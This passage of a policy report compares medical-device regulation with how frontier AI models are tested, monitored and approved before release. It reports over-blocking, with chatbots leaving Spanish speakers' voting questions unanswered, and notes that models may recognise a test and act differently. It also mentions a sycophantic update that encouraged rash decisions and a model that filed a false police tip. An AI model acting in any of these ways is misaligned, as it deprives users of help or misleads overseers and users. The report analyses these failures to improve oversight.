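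A developer can't make released weights expire, but it can host the model for several months before releasing them. Hosting wouldn't reveal what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, so the developer would also need to test the model with its safeguards off. Researchers and small companies would wait longer for the weights, but the developer could still correct mistakes during those months.

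## How far the comparison between devices and AI models holds

Medical devices can show what to ask of frontier models only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Written out in steps, the argument from one to the other is:

1. A passed test supports claims only about uses like the ones tested.
2. Evaluations of frontier models cover a small and uneven part of how people use them.
3. Surveillance after release doesn't reliably find the failures that those evaluations miss.
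4. Release decisions should therefore rest on stated coverage, justified comparisons with earlier models and active monitoring.

The last step also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that some of the missed failures do serious harm, and the second is that these measures would prevent enough of that harm to be worth their cost. The second is harder to judge, because nobody has compared the harm from models released with and without such measures.

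### Carrying results over to untested uses

The UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a program that tries out ways to regulate AI medical devices, concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't sufficiently represent real-world performance. Test results for a frontier model might carry over to real use better. Accurate oximeter readings on light skin are weak evidence of accuracy on dark skin, because melanin changes the signal the device depends on. But a model that writes good programs in one common language will probably manage in another, because it uses many of the same abilities for both.

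A model's score on one task can be strong evidence about its score on another. If scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.8 across many models, knowing a new model's score on one task reduces the uncertainty about the other by 40%, because the remaining spread is √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, times the original.

Abilities, however, probably carry over better than tendencies. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's mathematics and programming tests, but those results didn't indicate that it would encourage rash decisions. A more accurate premise is that a result carries over to a new use to the extent that the causes of success and failure stay the same.

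Developers can check whether test results for some kinds of conversation carry over to others. They could sort test conversations into ten kinds, predict the failure rate for each kind from the other nine, and compare the predictions with the measured rates. If the predictions are within one percentage point for nine kinds but 12 points too low for conversations with children, results from the other kinds don't carry over to children, and the developer needs to test those conversations separately. Even if all ten predictions were accurate, they would be weak evidence about a kind of use unlike any of the ten.

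Testers also have to infer the harm they care about from what they measure. Drug regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, because waiting to see who survives takes too long. In the 2025 Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, by Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, Microsoft scientist Chad Atalla said that AI testers do much the same, often by default. They count how often a model behaves in some way and assume that harm follows. Measuring the harm itself would take long studies of real users, and Atalla said the field had no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. He accepts that each model can't be held back until such studies finish, but wants them to run in the background.

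### Coverage without an intended use

The claim that evaluations cover a small part of use assumes a defined full range of uses, which a general assistant without a single intended use may not have. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, noted in 2024 that makers of general-purpose systems are also much less likely to make specific, testable claims.

This is a serious problem for any single coverage figure. A developer can truthfully report full coverage by dividing all use into "questions" and "tasks" and testing a few of each, or almost no coverage by dividing the same use into the 15,625 combinations described earlier.

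But if there is no definite set of uses to cover, the developer also has no definite set of uses for which it can call the model safe. A practical answer is to publish how uses are grouped along with the coverage figure, and to measure coverage against both the mix of uses in recent months, taken from usage data, and a fixed list of rare uses in which a failure could do great harm. Evaluations will probably leave large gaps under any reasonably detailed grouping, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

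Drug approvals suggest a format for stating these limits. In the podcast, political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained that the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, dose, frequency and method of taking it. An AI developer could similarly list the languages, conversation lengths and tools for which it has evidence. People would still use the model in other ways, as doctors do with devices, but they would know when they had gone beyond the evidence.

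Testers have a clearer target once someone builds a product with the model. Atalla gives the example of a model that helps people write emails in Outlook, where testers know the task and have some idea who the users are.

### Logs and fast repairs

The detailed logs and quick repairs described earlier are a good reason to doubt that surveillance misses failures, but only when the model is hosted and the failure is visible in the logs.

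Fast repair also helps less than it seems to. The number of people a fault affects before it is fixed is roughly:

*uses per day × failure rate × (days to detect + days to repair)*

Heavy use gives developers a lot of data, but it also means a fault does more harm each day it goes unnoticed. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, or 1,000 a day. If the developer takes 75 days to notice the fault, about as long as Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, and 30 days to fix it, there will be 105,000 bad conversations. Cutting the repair time to one day would still leave 76,000.

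Companies also have less incentive to cooperate with regulators after release. The AI Now Institute thinks premarket approval is potentially the most powerful stage of regulation because a company that wants to sell a product has every reason to cooperate. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to do follow-up studies. Rost also considers the FDA's monitoring of AI devices weaker than its premarket review, and reports staff cuts of about 15%. An AI developer's promise to study a model after release deserves similar caution unless the developer faces consequences for breaking it.

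### Why approval regulation may not fit

Carpenter and Ezell, of Harvard, examine approval regulation, a stricter proposal than stated coverage and monitoring. A company has to run tests, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling the product. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. They also want to keep the regulator's trust, because they will soon need approval for another product.

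This has worked for drugs partly because a molecule is easy to identify. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear how much change makes a new product. The same problem affects data collected after release. Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of people with the same hip implant, but reports about a model that every customer has modified may describe different systems. Stating the tested configuration helps show what the evidence covers, but it doesn't provide evidence about modified versions.

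An unreleased model can also be dangerous because someone could steal its weights and run them, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve some training runs or data centers as well as releases.

Uncertainty about the harms is a deeper problem. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think even the list may be incomplete for AI. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. Adversarial testing of AI models is more like a stress test of a bank, which covers only the disasters that people have imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

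A list of tested uses shows where the evidence ends, but not how likely a disaster is beyond that point. A developer that treated 95% coverage as a 5% risk of disaster would be seriously mistaken.

Responsibility is also divided among companies. The company that builds a model may know little about the products other companies make from it, and those companies may lack the expertise or access to test the model properly. Device regulators have the same problem with generative AI devices built on another company's model. The FDA apparently hasn't authorized any generative AI device yet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, so it has no proven solution for AI regulators to copy.

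A veto also has to be enforceable. A developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with looser rules, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that they are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell add that looser rules don't always prevail. European drug regulation used to be less strict than American regulation but became stricter over time.

They don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block new drugs and took most of a century to develop. They suggest learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while testing methods improve. Their objections are also weaker against a developer that voluntarily states its coverage, because this doesn't require a legal product category. But a voluntary statement gives no regulator the power to block a release, so a company can publish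 an alarming list of gaps and release the model anyway.

### Harms that allow no second try

Learning from lighter rules takes time, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms could be hard to recover from. The FDA gained its power to review new drugs before sale only after an untested solvent killed over 100 people in 1937. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cites this history as a reason for AI regulators to act before a comparable disaster.

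Monitoring alone can't solve the problem, because a catastrophe could happen while the developer is still gathering evidence. To rule out a catastrophic failure rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence, the developer would need three billion uses without a catastrophe. If the true rate were one in a billion, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe during those uses.

For such risks, a developer needs absolute limits, expert searches for the worst case and strong safeguards before anyone gets access, with monitoring as a backup. But not every imaginable disaster justifies a ban. Carpenter and Ezell warn against going straight from a horrific scenario to the most restrictive rule. A regulator should consider how people would respond to the danger and weigh the restriction's downsides.

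Device regulation offers even less help with evaluation awareness. An oximeter doesn't change its behavior because someone is testing it, so device regulators have never needed a way to check for this, but AI developers do. If a coverage statement leaves out the results of such checks, it could list a use as covered when the test showed only how the model behaves under observation.

### The case for borrowing from device regulation

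After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, are more novel and could be just as dangerous. It recommended a premarket approval gate for these models, along with independent audits and reports of near misses. It based the comparison of danger mainly on expert judgment because nobody had good measurements of the risks.

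It also answers the objection that regulators don't yet know what to test. Requiring approval can itself help regulators learn, because each application gives them information they wouldn't otherwise get. They could start with light requirements and extensive disclosure, then set firm pass marks once they understood the risks better. This plan is persuasive for ordinary harms such as wrong medical answers, but its protection against catastrophic harms would be weakest at the start, when regulators know the least.

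AI Now argues that companies learned much more about how drugs work because they had to produce evidence before they could sell them. But it thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications much better than the general models they are built on, whose possible harms may be impossible to list fully in advance. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

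The two groups partly agree, since the Ada Lovelace Institute also wants regulators to address context-dependent risks at the application level. A sensible division is to test the general model for dangers that could arise in almost any product built on it, such as information about biological weapons, and to test each product for failures that depend on its users. A company that makes both the model and the chatbot is responsible for both kinds of testing.

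Both groups also want evidence of benefit. AI Now points out that policymakers have concentrated on AI's harms, while the FDA asks whether a product is safe and whether it works. Evidence of benefit matters for subgroups because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing too often. Atalla calls this over-blocking and thinks developers should track it more closely. The chatbots that often gave Spanish speakers no answer about voting would look safe on a test that counted only false statements.

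Aboy and Minssen wrote their study of medical devices for Microsoft, which also commissioned studies of seven other fields, including aviation and nuclear energy. In its overview of all eight studies, Microsoft found that strict testing before release gives strong assurance of safety but is expensive and slow to adapt. The company considers none of the fields a perfect comparison for AI and draws particularly on genome editing and nanoscience, where the risks, like those of AI, depend heavily on the application.

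Microsoft sells AI products and would benefit from flexible rules. But AI Now, which wants much tougher penalties for the biggest companies, agrees that safety is easier to judge in a particular application, which makes the point more credible. In the podcast, Minssen defended strict testing for high-risk devices, especially implants and devices that sustain life, as long as regulators have enough money and staff to enforce the rules.

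### The cost of delay

An FDA for AI came close to becoming US policy in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that AI models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down his remarks within the administration, according to Tech Policy Press. The June executive order set up only the voluntary review described earlier, which can take up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). In July the departing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

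Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton revived the idea of FDA-style approval for AI in October, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He said drug companies spend about a billion dollars on the work needed to convince the FDA, and AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes him as guessing that the situation could be much worse within a year or two. That would make a requirement more urgent, but it wouldn't determine what the companies should have to prove.

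Critics reply that people can die when approval delays useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, gives the example of beta blockers. The FDA approved one of these heart drugs, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that officials get blamed for a dangerous drug but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, and that large companies can survive a slow process better than startups.

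These costs matter, but the essay's comparison of timescales is misleading. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically lasts. The drug figure includes discovery and trials as well as the FDA's review. A one-month review would take up about 7–10% of a model's life, and people could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A six-month review would take up 40–60%, which would be hard to justify for most models.

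Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the quality of the test. Let *p* be the chance that a new model has a serious fault, *q* the chance that the extra testing finds it, *H* the harm this would prevent, *b* the daily benefit of the new model over the old one and *d* the number of days. The delay pays off if:

*p × q × H > b × d*

Suppose *p* is 2%, *H* is 10,000 units, *b* is one unit and the delay is 30 days. If testing finds half of such faults, it prevents 100 units of harm on average, while the delay loses 30 units. If it finds only a tenth, it prevents 20 and the delay still loses 30. A slow test that finds few faults can therefore be worse than no test, even before counting its effect on people's trust.

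### False assurance

A weak clearance can do harm by making people trust a product too much. Suppose 10% of new models have a certain serious fault, and a test catches 30% of the faulty ones without failing any good ones. About 7.2% of the models that pass still have the fault. If an official pass leads people to use a model 50% more for risky work, the expected harm per released model is higher than without the test (1.5 × 7.2% = 10.8%, compared with 10%).

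Carpenter emphasizes the opposite effect. He thinks debates about the FDA focus too much on speed and safety and too little on confidence, which matters because patients and doctors can't easily tell for themselves whether a drug works. Both effects can occur, depending on how much the buyer learns from a pass. A label that reads "tested in English, in conversations of up to 50 messages, without access to email" gives people a reason to trust the model for some uses and be careful with others.

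Secrecy makes false assurance worse. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called FDA-style approval deeply flawed but argued that the White House's informal vetting might be worse. Even after Anthropic's withdrawn models returned, the public didn't know what had made them too dangerous or, later, safe enough. A formal process would at least have included published reasons and a way to appeal. This conclusion is more persuasive because it comes from an opponent of licensing, and it supports requiring regulators as well as developers to state their evidence.

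An approval agency isn't the only way to do this. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) proposes independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision. Either approach could require coverage statements. An industry-funded body would need protection from the companies that pay for it. The FDA needs the same protection because user fees fund part of its reviews.

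### What a collection of failures can prove

The main device cases in this report are all known failures or disputed products, so they are a biased sample. Pulse oximeters, Epic's sepsis model and DePuy's hip show how a product can pass its tests and then perform worse than expected, but they can't show how often this happens, and most cleared devices are never recalled.

Studying only failures can also make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 failed devices had narrow test populations. If 800 of 1,000 successful devices did too, narrow testing doesn't help predict failure. If only 400 of the successful devices did, the odds of failure are six times as high for narrowly tested devices. Someone who studies only the 100 failures can't tell which is the case. The *JAMA* study of recalled predicates is more convincing than the DePuy hip story because it included matched devices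 whose predicates had no serious recall.

The low recall rate doesn't show how common subgroup failures are either, because such a failure may never lead to a recall. Testing a random sample of cleared devices for differences in performance between important groups would give a better estimate. If 60 randomly chosen devices showed no serious subgroup failure, the share of all cleared devices with one would probably be below 5%. The study of 34 common oximeters did similar testing on one type of device, but skin tone was already known to be a problem for oximeters.

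The AI examples are biased toward failures too, since a chatbot that answers voting questions correctly rarely makes the news. But one well-documented failure is enough to show that passing a test doesn't guarantee good results in untested uses. Showing that broader testing would prevent a lot of harm requires evidence about how often failures occur, which is much scarcer for both devices and AI models.

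### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from devices | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Report results for important subgroups, with the number of tests | Directly | An average can hide a failure in either kind of product |
| State the exact version and conditions tested | Directly | Different settings or safeguards can change the result |
| Set pass marks before seeing the results | Directly | A developer can otherwise lower the bar after a bad result |
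| Compare new versions with a fixed baseline | Directly | Small declines can add up over many versions |
| Define who and what the test covers | With changes | Without a single intended use, developers need a published list of uses that they update from usage data |
| Clear a product by comparing it with an earlier one | With changes | The comparison has to include behavior as well as ability, and check for evaluation awareness |
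| Monitor products after sale | With changes | Monitoring should start with internal use and combine log searches with follow-up of users |
| Recall faulty products | With changes | Developers can withdraw hosted models quickly but can't recall released weights |
| Require approval before sale | With changes | Regulators first need to define the product, the severe risks and the pass marks |
| Assume that being tested doesn't change the product's behavior | No | A model may recognize a test and act differently |
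| Tighten the rules after early harm | Not for catastrophic risks | The first failure could be too severe |
| Rely on doctors and insurers as a further check | Not for most uses | Most people use a general assistant without a professional in between |
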